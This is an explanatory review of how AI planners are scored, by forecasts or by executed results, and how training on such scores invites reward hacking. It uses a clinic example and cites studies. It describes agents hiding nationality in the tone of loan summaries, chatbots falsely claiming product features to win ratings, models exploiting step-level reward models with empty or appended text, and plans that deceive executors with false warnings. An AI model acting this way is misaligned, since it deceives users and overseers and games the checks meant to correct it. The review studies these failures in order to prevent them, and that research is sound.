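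Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found better forecasts for a narrower kind of plan. They collected 2,653 records of changes to AI systems, such as a different learning rate or model design, and their measured effects. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it hadn't seen. Across five settings, the average correlation between its ranking and the true ranking was 0.51 without past records from the same setting and 0.77 with them. At those correlations, the top-scored change out of 100 would be about 1.3 standard deviations better than average without the records and just under 2 with them.

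The past records mattered more than the choice of forecaster. In one setting, the correlations for 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records outperformed the strongest without them. Advance scores therefore become this accurate only after people have carried out many similar plans. The same is true of evaluators trained on past outcomes, as in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026).

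These figures don't show that language models forecast better than the human reviewers, because the two tasks differed. A computer measured the effect of each change in the records, while people scored the finished projects in the ideation–execution study. The changes were also easier to describe exactly than a new research method. The forecasters had an easier task than an evaluator used to train a planner would, because nobody had trained a planner to earn high forecasts from them.

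### Both scores on the same task

A direct test of the two regimes would train one copy of a planner on forecasts and another on results, then carry out plans from both. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a training system that would make this test simple. A language model predicts how well an AI-written solution would perform, and the training program uses that prediction in place of the measured score, with everything else unchanged. Training then raises the predicted score, which can differ from the real one. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the system also carries out some solutions at every training step and uses their results to rescale the predictions, so it isn't a pure case of advance scoring.

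Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, compared predictions with results in a search for better machine learning programs. They trained a model on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already been run, so that it could predict which new program would do better. Using its choices made three existing search systems 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, and their average scores either improved or stayed within 0.01 of the originals. But this tests predictions for choosing between programs, which is less demanding than using them to train the model that writes the programs.

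*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared models trained on different scores for the same task. A computer could check every answer exactly, so the researchers trained one model on the true score and others on deliberately flawed scores, and recorded the true score of every answer. Training on one flawed score lowered the model's true score in every repetition, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them. A second flawed score, with a different kind of error, led to worse exploitation. However, the answers weren't plans, and luck didn't affect the true score as it affects a clinic's waiting times.

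Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for plans that people carry out. Carrying out 50 plans from each of two planners would cost about $270,000 at the ideation–execution study's rates, not counting reviews. Even 100 plans might be too few, since the study's 43 projects were not enough to establish whether a 0.66-point difference in effectiveness was real.

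## Evaluators that predict or simulate outcomes

When plans are scored in advance, better forecasts reduce the loss in performance. But an evaluator who forecast every result perfectly would give each plan the same score it would get if graded by its results. Training would then favour the same plans as grading by results, including any that do well by distorting the records.

The clinic's administrator rated the two monthly proposals at 7 for the log of arrivals and 2 for the nurses' registration, which sets up the trick of registering patients late. If she had based her ratings on a perfect forecast of February's recorded waits, they would have been 9 and 15, and training would have favoured the trick.

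The planner still has no stake in how its plan is carried out, but an evaluator who forecasts results perfectly will reward it for the same things that a result score would. For example, if the administrator's forecast accounts for the chance that the manager rejects a plan, she will give a higher score to a plan with a misleading sentence that she expects to persuade him.

Grading a plan by a forecast, even an imperfect one, differs from grading it by its results because effects the evaluator doesn't expect can't raise the score. How much protection this gives depends on where the forecast comes from.

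### Approval for whatever brings berries

In Ngo's berry example, a supervisor who approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries encourages the same indirect steps, such as gaining power, that rewarding the berries themselves would. Ngo said that many ways of giving approval would be safe, but that this is no advantage if none of them also teaches the agent to do the job well.

Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove of a seizure of power when she saw it. Ngo answered that she could then penalise it just as well through a reward. He also doubted that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward, since a small error in how she forms her approval could affect how she judges many actions.

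Turner agreed with Shah. He argued that approval would produce a dangerous strategy only if many more or less separate judgements fit together, and he wasn't convinced that they would. Ngo didn't accept that the judgements were separate, because the supervisor makes each one by asking whether the action leads to the same goal.

Ngo also showed that any approval can be rewritten as an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal. If M is the score that myopic training gives to a step, the equivalent reward is

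reward for a step = M(step) − γ × M(best next step)

With γ set to 1, the nurses' registration has an M of 2 in January, and late registration has an M of 15 in February. The equivalent rewards are 2 − 15 = −13 in January and 15 in February, which add up to 2. For the log, the rewards are 7 − 9 = −2 in January and 9 in February, which add up to 7. Ordinary training on these rewards therefore also favours the log.

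The equivalence is of limited use to developers, because the January reward has to include a penalty of 13 for setting up the trick, and a developer who had never thought of the trick wouldn't know to add the penalty. Shah saw no reason to make the conversion, since the agent can already learn from approval which step deserves the credit, and would have to work this out again from an ordinary reward.

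Shah's reply to the berry argument works when the overseer recognises the bad step. It also works when she doesn't foresee that the step will pay off, because then she gives it no credit. The danger arises when she can tell that a step will pay off but not why. Ngo expected this to be common among overseers good enough to train a capable agent. He thought predictions detailed enough to identify the right nuts and bolts for a rocket would also reproduce any manipulation in the agent's later work, because engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

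### Six ways to produce approval

*MONA* lists six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They differ mainly in how much the approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves. The table applies them, with invented scores, to the January proposal that nurses take over registration. The log would score at most 9.

| Where the January score comes from | Score | What the planner can gain from |
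|---|---|---|
| The administrator predicts what she would do next herself | 2 | Steps that she could use, or wrongly believes she could |
| She predicts how useful the step will be to the planner | 2 | Steps that look useful to her |
| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | 15 | Anything the forecaster foresees, including tricks she would miss |
| She carries out February's work herself, in a simulation or at the clinic | 2 or 15 | Steering her into finishing a trick |
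| A copy of the planner carries it out in a simulation | 15 | Any trick that works in the simulation |
| The planner carries it out at the clinic and she waits for the result | 15 | Any trick that works at the clinic |

With the first method, the administrator sees little use in the proposal because she would never choose to register patients late. The second method lets her approve of groundwork that only the planner could build on, but she still gives the nurses' registration a low score because she hasn't guessed what the planner would do with it.

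If traders in the prediction market bet on February's recorded wait before anyone has acted, one of them may work out that the planner will propose late registration and buy until the market predicts a 15-minute cut. The administrator then enters 15 without knowing why the market predicts it. The DeepMind researchers give a similar example from their loan experiment, in which traders notice that a summary secretly conveys the applicant's nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted the summary to do this.

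When the administrator does February's work herself, she won't manipulate the recorded wait on purpose, but the January proposal might lead her to do so by accident. It could include advice that nurses should complete the registration form "once they are ready to receive the patient". If she follows this advice, the recorded wait falls and the proposal gets the credit.

A simulation can rule out some tricks by leaving out what they depend on. If the simulated clinic counts waiting time from the moment a patient walks in, registering patients late doesn't improve the plan's score. But if the developers copied the clinic's records system, which counts from registration, the trick works as well as it would in reality. Training with that copy is then the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

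When the whole trick is written in a single document, as in plan C, the planner has no later decisions to predict, so the evaluator only has to forecast what the staff will do and what the clinic will record. With any of these methods, an accurate forecast of plan C's recorded wait is 15 minutes, so she has to forecast the real wait instead or reject the plan outright.

The DeepMind researchers left it to others to find out which method best balances safety and performance. Heath began this comparison in the camera game but didn't test approval based on simulated outcomes.

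### Running a frozen model forward

A DeepMind experiment shows that approval can go wrong when it depends on outcomes. In the loan task, *MONA* compares two kinds of approval for the agent's summary. One came from the monitor, which checked for the forbidden detail, the applicant's nationality. For the other, the researchers had a frozen model, which they didn't train, decide on the loan using the summary, and used the reward for its decision as the approval.

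Training was myopic in both cases. Agents approved by the monitor didn't use nationality, but those approved through the frozen model's decisions learned to convey it through the tone of the summary, which swayed that model. Changing only the nationality in an application changed the decision.

Two summaries by an agent with ordinary training show how tone can convey the information. Both described an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In one, she was Welsh, which in this data meant that accepting her was the rewarded decision, and the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. In the other, she was English but otherwise identical, and the agent warned that she had very little disposable income.

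Using a frozen model stops the agent from coordinating with its own later decisions. But the agent can still learn what influences the frozen model's output, because the model responds to the same wording in the same way every time.

This matters for planners because developers might want to give each plan to a model that plays the manager, let it accept or reject the plan, and simulate the results of accepted plans. The score would be final before any real manager read the plan, but the planner would have a reason to mislead the simulated manager. If real managers respond to the same wording, the planner will have learned to mislead them too.

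### Approval after the whole sequence

Ngo used *semi-myopia* to mean a compromise in which an overseer watches the whole sequence of actions before scoring each one. If people have already carried out the plan, these scores are based on its results, even though a person assigns them.

Ngo thought the method was worth exploring. People can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacted, and a business idea better after someone has tried it. The later steps can also expose bad intentions. If an agent's plan changes sharply when its supervisor starts paying more attention, the original plan was probably manipulative, and the supervisor can go back and lower its grade.

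Shah pointed out that most reinforcement learning programs don't use any rewards until a sequence is over, so waiting until then to score the steps wouldn't slow them down. But an overseer who has seen the results may reward earlier steps for them, as ordinary training does automatically. At the end of February, the clinic administrator sees that the recorded wait has fallen by 15 minutes. It fell because nurses are registering patients late. If she doesn't know this, she will probably credit both proposals, and training will reinforce the whole trick. If she notices it, she can give both proposals a low score. Seeing the results therefore helps her penalise tricks she can recognise afterwards, but will probably lead her to reward any she still doesn't recognise.

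Shah accepted that an overseer who worries about manipulation over a certain number of steps should score the agent's steps before it takes that many.

### Ratings after a simulated purchase

The strongest evidence for showing outcomes to evaluators comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. Developers often train such chatbots on ratings that users give at the end of the conversation, when they can only guess how well the advice will turn out. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making users too optimistic.

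Their remedy, *hindsight simulation*, adds two steps before the evaluator rates the chatbot's advice. First, a simulated user acts on the advice, for example by buying a television. Then a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature the user wanted. This model doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't make its prediction more favorable.

In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the user had to ask about them. A larger language model played the user, the evaluator and the simulator. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between conversations and scored the user's choice. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the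 price paid.

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the user's satisfaction rose but this measure of utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the user wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had it, while the one trained with hindsight simulation said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways. The participants rated the advice, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, rated the advice again, and chose whether to keep their purchase.

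| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings were little help in identifying the honest one. Hindsight simulation also made the chatbot more truthful on some tests unrelated to shopping.

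*MONA* answers that telling users what they want to hear is a single-step hack, while the main danger of scoring in hindsight is that it can lead to multi-step hacks, as in the experiment with the frozen loan model. For future systems far more capable than people, the DeepMind researchers think it will be safer to keep scoring in advance and to deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

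The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ in what the model can change. The chatbot can mislead a shopper about a television but can't change its resolution, so a simulation that reports the resolution corrects the lie without giving the chatbot anything new to exploit. In the loan task, the agent's own summary could sway the simulated decision, and the researchers had deliberately built the reward to favour using nationality.

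The shopping experiment also doesn't show that evaluators need to see outcomes. Its evaluators misjudged the chatbot because they didn't know the products' features. An evaluator who could read the same product list as the chatbot would have caught the false claim about the televisions before anyone bought one. The clinic administrator could also find out in advance whether nurses are allowed to order blood tests. Hindsight would help her more with things nobody can look up, such as whether reception will keep to a new timetable.

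### Evaluators fitted to completed attempts

Developers can also train an evaluator on outcomes and then use its predictions in place of the outcomes. Research on mathematics has done this for single steps of a solution, because human labels like those Lightman and colleagues used are expensive to collect. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a 2024 method called Math-Shepherd automated the labels with *Monte Carlo estimation*, which estimates a probability from repeated random trials. A model completes an unfinished solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. If six of eight completions are right, the step gets 0.75. Later work found that a language model produced better labels by judging the steps directly.

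*MONA* rules out labels made from completions because such labels depend on the consequences of a step. With the invented pass rates used earlier for DeepMind's programming task, writing thorough tests would get a label of about 0.6, and writing trivial ones would get 1. An evaluator fitted to these labels would score trivial tests higher, so even myopic training would reinforce writing them.

Heath also based approval for the camera game on recorded outcomes, but he subtracted the predicted chance of cheating. The subtraction works only for kinds of cheating that somebody has already recognised in the records.

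A fitted evaluator also makes its own mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on difficult competition problems, using only the scores from a step-level reward model. They tried two reward models, one that estimates the chance that a solution will succeed and one that looks for the first wrong step. With the first, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the second, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps and the share of correct answers fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which scored well because it contained no error.

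Tiwari and colleagues also reworded solutions written by the model trained on the first evaluator, without changing the mathematics. This removed 43% of the model's score gain on new problems, so much of the gain had come from style. The trained model was small and could rarely solve such problems, so training had little correct work to reinforce. A stronger model might have learned more from the same scores.

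Other recent work found similar failures. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models exploited both an evaluator trained on labelled steps and one trained without labels, although they took considerably longer to exploit the second. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to follow a failed solution with a different problem and its correct solution, and the evaluator gave the response full marks. Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

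With that rule in place, training with the best evaluator in *ScalePRM* produced a better model than training with checks against the true answers. This suggests that predicted scores can sometimes be more useful for training than actual results, perhaps because they also reflect the quality of the reasoning. But the trained model was a Qwen2.5-Math model, and *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites evidence that these models improve substantially even when trained with random scores, so the advantage may not carry over to other models.

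### Refitting the evaluator on the planner's own plans

An evaluator fitted once to old results goes out of date as the planner learns to write new kinds of plans. The obvious remedy is to carry out some of the planner's plans, refit the evaluator to the results, and continue training. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* describes a limited version of this, which uses some measured results at each training step to rescale the evaluator's predictions.

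Refitting can bring back the tricks that advance scoring was meant to exclude. Suppose an evaluator has learned from old clinic plans, none of which changed how patients register. It forecasts a 9.3-minute cut for the new timetable, which is correct on average, and a 2-minute cut for plan C. Each quarter the clinic carries out a sample of the planner's plans, including at least one copy of plan C, and records a 15-minute cut for plan C. If each refit moves the forecast halfway to the recorded result, the forecast for plan C changes as follows.

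| | Plan C | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 2 | 9.3 |
| After one refit | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| After two refits | 11.75 | 9.3 |

After two refits, training favours plan C. The evaluator scored every plan before anyone carried it out, and no plan's result changed its own score. But the evaluator learned from the results of earlier copies to reward later ones, so over several quarters this works much like training on results. The same loop can connect a planner's earlier outputs to its later scores in other ways, such as through the feedback across episodes discussed below.

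The loop works only if the planner keeps producing plan C while that plan's score is low. If training has almost eliminated the plan before the first refit, the clinic may never carry it out. Refitting early, while the plans still vary a lot, is therefore more likely to reveal both good surprises and tricks.

If the developers record a zero for every plan the manager rejects, the evaluator learns to forecast eQ and so learns the manager's tastes. For the two plans compared earlier, it would forecast 0.27 for the dry but better plan A and 0.48 for the glowing plan B. The planner would then gain from persuasive writing, even though its score no longer depended on the manager's actual decision.

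If the developers never refit the evaluator, the planner would go on exploiting the same errors. For example, the evaluator would still overrate plans with tables of guessed costs, which don't help. The developers could instead review each refit before using it. If a refit moves plans that change registration from 2 to 8.5, the administrator should ask why the recorded wait fell. If she finds that patients wait as long as before, she can correct the result before the developers adopt a refit based on it.

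### Accuracy, independence and understanding

The accuracy of a forecast determines how much performance the developers keep, but it doesn't make the planner safer. A perfect forecast of the recorded wait is the worst score for the clinic to use in January, because it ranks the registration trick first. Forecasting the real wait would be better, but developers often have no reliable measurements of what they really want to improve.

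If the score doesn't depend on the planner's results, the usual way for an unnoticed trick to earn credit is gone. The frozen loan model and the refitted evaluator lacked this independence. The prediction market had it but still rewarded the trick, because the traders predicted the fall in the recorded wait and the administrator accepted their forecast without knowing the reason.

Most importantly, the evaluator should give credit only for effects whose causes she understands and accepts. Keeping her evaluation independent of results helps, because results show her that something worked, but not how. Pursuing accurate forecasts is safe when they come with an explanation of what would cause the predicted effects.

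The administrator could apply this to the market by asking traders to explain their forecasts. They predict that the log will cut waits by 9 minutes because arrival times will allow a better timetable. She accepts this reason and raises the log's score from 7 to 9. They predict a cut of 15 minutes for the nurses' registration because the planner will arrange for patients to be registered late, and she gives no credit for that. The log ranks higher, and its score is more accurate than one she could have produced alone.

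This depends on the traders giving their real reasons. If one of them says that nurses register patients faster, and she believes him, the trick still gets its 15 points. A proposal that would shorten waits would get no points if nobody could explain why it works.

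## Separating the quality of a plan from execution and chance

If a clinic adopts the new timetable and its average wait falls by only 3 minutes, the timetable may be poor, reception may have stopped following it, or the winter may have been unusually busy. The result score is 3 in every case. We can write any result as

result = plan quality + execution + chance

*Plan quality* is the mean result the plan would have across a stated group of executors, such as all the outpatient clinics that might use it. *Execution* is how much better or worse one executor does with the plan, on average, than the group does. *Chance* is the remaining variation in the result, which averages zero.

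In the invented figures used so far, the timetable cuts 12 minutes if reception keeps to it and 3 minutes otherwise. If 70% of clinics keep to it, the timetable's plan quality is 9.3 minutes.

| What happens | Plan quality | Execution | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reception keeps to the timetable | 9.3 | +2.7 | 0 | 12 |
| Reception goes back to block booking | 9.3 | −6.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reception keeps to it, but there is a flu outbreak | 9.3 | +2.7 | −16 | −4 |

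### What averages out

Suppose chance moves the result at a single clinic by about 10 minutes either way (one standard deviation). Its effect on the average of n clinics is then about 10/√n, which is 1 minute for 100 clinics and 0.1 minutes for 10,000. Chance slows training because the developers need more executions, but on average it doesn't push the planner in a wrong direction.

Differences between executors also average out if they are unrelated to the plan, but not if the plan itself changes how people carry it out. Suppose a second version of the timetable falsely warns of an inspection of the reception desk, which raises the share of clinics that keep to it from 70% to 90%. Its mean result is 11.1 minutes, 1.8 more than the honest version's. That lead remains after 10,000 clinics, by which point the data clearly show that the version with the false warning scores better.

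The person who reads and carries out the plan can cause the same problem. If energetic managers tend to pick ambitious plans and also run their clinics well, the results will make ambitious plans look better than they are, however many clinics take part.

### How many executions it takes

To see how expensive luck can be, take a result that is simply whether the clinic meets its waiting-time target. One plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. The usual formula for the number of executions of each plan is

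n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good plans to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here n is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385.

| Success rate of the better plan | Executions of each plan needed to tell it from one that succeeds 50% of the time |
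|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |

Executing each of two research plans 385 times would cost about $2.1 million at the roughly $2,700 per project that the ideation–execution study paid. Recording the minutes saved instead of a yes or no would reduce the number of executions needed. Timing more patients at the same clinic would help less, because a flu outbreak lengthens the wait for all of them at once.

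Most real plans are carried out once, if at all. Suppose we think a plan is equally likely to have a 60% or a 50% chance of meeting its target, and the one clinic that tries it succeeds. The probability that the plan is the 60% kind rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. A failure would lower it to about 44%. Anyone who rewards or blames a planner for one such result is mostly responding to luck.

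A model can still learn from plans that people carry out only once, because different plans share features. If a clinic carries out 385 plans with a trial week and 385 similar plans without one, each of them once, the results can show whether trial weeks help. They can't show which of the 770 plans was best, or whether an idea that appeared in only three of them was good.

### Judging a decision after seeing the result

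The developers could ask someone to read the plan, learn what happened, and grade only the plan, but people are bad at keeping the outcome from affecting the grade. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short cases of medical decisions, including the odds the decision maker had faced. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

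In one case that Baron and Hershey gave to students, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man had died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey called this effect *outcome bias*. They asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no also showed the bias.

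In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey separated the decision from its execution by telling 29 students that the physician never performed the operation and had no control over which member of the hospital staff did. The students still rated the decision higher after a good result, by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. In a pilot version without that statement, some participants had said that the outcome reflected on the physician's surgical skill, so they were judging the execution along with the decision.

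Outcome bias can even reverse a ranking. In the last experiment, people read about a student who drew two cards, winning $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. The student drew first from a deck with unknown proportions of red and black, then switched to an ordinary deck. Drawing a red card suggests that the unknown deck is rich in red, so switching is a mistake after a red card but makes sense after a black one. Yet of the people who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of those who read that the student had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

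These studies were small, and in most of them each student saw the same case with both outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was about 1.1 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. It also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, whose ratings averaged 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Since no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, we can't tell from the experiment whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

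A human grader who knows the result will probably bring this bias into training. When the physician made the decision, the gap was 1.36 points on the scale from −3 to 3. If the clinic's administrator graded plans with the same bias, anything that raised the chance of a good result by ten percentage points, including a false warning to reception, would add about 0.14 points to a plan's expected grade. The planner would again benefit from influencing execution, even though her grade would look like a judgement of the plan.

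Results are sometimes valid evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey note that a judge can learn from the outcome if the decision maker knew something the judge didn't, or if similar decisions lie ahead. The first condition applied to the evaluators in the shopping experiment, who didn't know the televisions' features. An administrator who had all the facts when she first read the plan can learn much less from one clinic's results.

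### Choosing who carries out each plan

*Random assignment* prevents good executors from systematically ending up with certain plans. Suppose well-run clinics cut 2 minutes more than average with any plan and badly run ones cut 2 minutes less. If 80% of the clinics that choose plan X are well run and 80% of those that choose plan Y are badly run, X gains 1.2 minutes from its executors and Y loses 1.2. X then looks 2.4 minutes better than Y even if the two are equally good. If a lottery decides which clinic gets which plan, this gap averages zero. The ideation–execution study assigned its researchers to ideas at random for this reason. A lottery doesn't stop a plan from influencing the clinic that receives it, so the false inspection warning would still improve the plan's results.

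Having several executors carry out each plan makes its score more reliable. If differences between clinics have a standard deviation of 4 minutes and chance has one of 6, a single result misses the plan's quality by about √(16 + 36) = 7.2 minutes. Four runs at the same clinic reduce that to √(16 + 9) = 5, because only chance averages out. One run at each of four clinics reduces it to 3.6. Using four clinics also shows how much the plan depends on who carries it out. Results of 12, 11, 12 and 3 suggest a plan that works when people follow it, while 9, 10, 9 and 10 suggest a plan that almost anyone can carry out. But the same four clinics could have tried four different plans, which may teach a planner more.

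### Checking whether people followed the plan

An observer can rate how faithfully the staff followed the plan. If she notes that reception stopped using the new timetable in week five, a cut of only 3 minutes doesn't necessarily mean that the timetable doesn't work.

It is safer to keep every execution and use the ratings to explain the results than to count only the faithful executions. Counting only those would raise the timetable's score from 9.3 to 12, but a plan that only one clinic in ten can follow would be judged on that clinic's results alone. Staff also tend to abandon plans that are going badly. Excluding those executions would reward the planner when staff abandon its failing plans early, much as Composer gained from invalid commands when its developers discarded those examples.

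These ratings can be more exact for self-driving cars, because software can record both the planned path and the path driven. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Are Not Executions*, studied planners that choose a path by predicting each option's outcome. The predictions assume that the car will follow a path as it did in training, but a different controller (the software that steers and brakes) may follow it differently. Their system learns how a controller follows paths from pairs of planned and driven paths, then corrects the predictions without altering the planned path. This improved planning with controllers that were new to the system, especially in difficult driving scenes.

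### Comparing the result with what was foreseeable

A plan for the winter months should allow for flu, but not for a burst water main. The administrator can quantify that allowance if she writes down her forecasts before the clinic starts. For example, she might expect the timetable to save 9 minutes in a normal winter and 2 in a bad flu season. If the flu is bad and the clinic saves 1 minute, the plan did 1 minute worse than she forecast for those conditions, not the 8 minutes worse that a comparison with a normal winter would give.

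She has to write the forecasts beforehand because she can't rely on her memory afterward. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome would have seemed to others. An administrator who has lived through the burst water main may feel that the planner should have seen it coming. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly using only what the person who made it knew at the time.

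### Subtracting measurable luck

Some luck can be measured and taken out of the score. Statisticians call the method *control variates*, and Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its general form:

adjusted result = result − c × (luck measure − its expected value)

At the clinic, the luck measure could be the number of patients. If every 10 extra patients a week add a minute to the average wait, c is −0.1. In the flu outbreak, 160 extra patients a week turned a cut of 12 minutes into a rise of 4, so the adjusted result is a cut of −4 + 0.1 × 160 = 12 minutes. The best choice of c reduces the variance to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between the luck measure and the result. If r were 0.8, the clinic would need only 36% as many executions for the same precision.

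Poker researchers have gone furthest in separating skill from luck. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by a margin the professionals would consider huge, yet the result was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to get more information from each hand. If a pair of aces is worth 8 chips more than an average deal, a player who wins 10 chips with aces gets credit for only 2. AIVAT makes a correction like this for every card dealt. When a player's strategy is known, it also corrects for the player's own random choices and averages over the other private cards the player could have held.

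In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting for luck in this way reduced the standard deviation of the result by just under 69%, from 26.0 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a firm conclusion is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. The corrections use rough estimates of each situation's value. Better estimates remove more luck, but even bad ones don't favour either player, because each correction averages zero. Burch and colleagues note that a player therefore can't look better by adapting to the scoring method. Developers want the same property in a planner's score.

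The people doing the scoring can still cheat. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in an experiment against human professionals, but AIVAT's corrections showed that it had played better than they did. Kim and Sandholm took the hands from that experiment and chose the estimates behind the corrections after seeing the results. This let them make every player appear to win by 20 times the margin that poker players call immense, even though one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also "prove" both that each player had won and that each had lost. Whoever adjusts a planner's scores therefore has to choose the method before looking at the results.

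Luck is harder to adjust for in clinics than in poker because the expected number of winter patients is an estimate, while the odds of being dealt an ace are known. A planner can also affect some measures of luck. If its plan invites people in for unnecessary check-ups, the adjustment above credits it with a minute for every 10 check-ups. Patient numbers at neighbouring clinics would be a safer measure.

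### Sharing credit between planner and executor

Nobody knows how likely a receptionist is to keep to a timetable, but when a language model carries out the plan, developers can run the model again with a different plan, or with none, and see what changes. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use this comparison to decide how much credit to give the planner.

In the simplest systems, one model writes the plan, workers (other models or copies of the same one) carry out its parts, and all of them get 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A good plan therefore gets 0 if a worker's mistake makes the answer wrong, and a poor plan gets 1 if the workers reach the right answer despite it.

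Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a planner called EAGLET by having an executor attempt each task twice, once with the plan and once without. The plan scores a point only if the executor completes more of the task with it. Each step saved multiplies the score by 1.2, so a plan that also shortens the work from 12 steps to 10 scores 1.44. The comparison removes much of the effect of the executor's skill from the score, because the same executor makes both attempts.

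EAGLET also used two executors, a novice and a version of the same model further trained on the tasks, and added their scores. It argues that with one capable executor, a planner can learn "false patterns", because such an executor may succeed despite a bad plan. In a simulation of household tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 without a plan and 84.0 with EAGLET's. When the planner was trained only on the novice's completion rate, GPT-4.1 scored 81.5. The more careful scoring therefore added 2.5 points, and most of the benefit came from having a trained planner at all.

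SHARP, a method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), estimates each worker's contribution by hiding that worker's part of the record and checking whether the final answer is still right. The worker gets a credit of 1 if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 if nothing changes. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Every model also gets the shared score for the final answer and a smaller reward for using its tools correctly. On four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.6, compared with 30.8 for the best system that used only a shared score.

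The planner's credit in SHARP still depends on how well its workers perform, and it can undervalue caution. If a planner has two workers look up the same fact and both find it, removing either one changes nothing, so both workers get 0 credit and so does the planner. The duplicate lookup was a sensible precaution, but only the shared score rewards it.

A fairer division is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose a skilled team alone cuts 2 minutes, the plan with an ordinary team cuts 6, and the plan with the skilled team cuts 12. The plan adds 6 if it comes first and 12 − 2 = 10 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 8 minutes, and the team's is the remaining 4. The calculation requires results for 4 combinations with two parties, but 1,024 with ten. For this reason, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization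 for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says the method often takes too much computation and uses comparisons that need less. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), researchers have done little work on crediting a planner's decisions about whether to bring in workers and which ones.

### Planners that fit one executor

A planner that always works with the same executor can learn to compensate for that executor's habits. If a clinic's reception desk adds five minutes to every appointment, for example, training on the results teaches the planner to write 10-minute slots for visits that take 15. At another clinic, where reception follows the plan exactly, those slots are too short and the queue grows all morning. Language-model executors also have limits, which may be partly why the idea generator trained on executed results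 drifted towards simple changes.

*DCAS* (2026) measured how well such learning carries over to unfamiliar programs. Its developers trained a model to plan and carry out software repairs, using records from one version of Claude Code, a program that gives a model tools for working on code. With that version, the share of problems solved rose from 42.8% to 55.8%. The gains were smaller in two unfamiliar programs, from 46.0% to 49.4% and from 35.4% to 42.4%. Part of each gain came from asking the model to write a plan first, which also helped the untrained model. The model also learned to execute, so these figures don't isolate the change in its planning.

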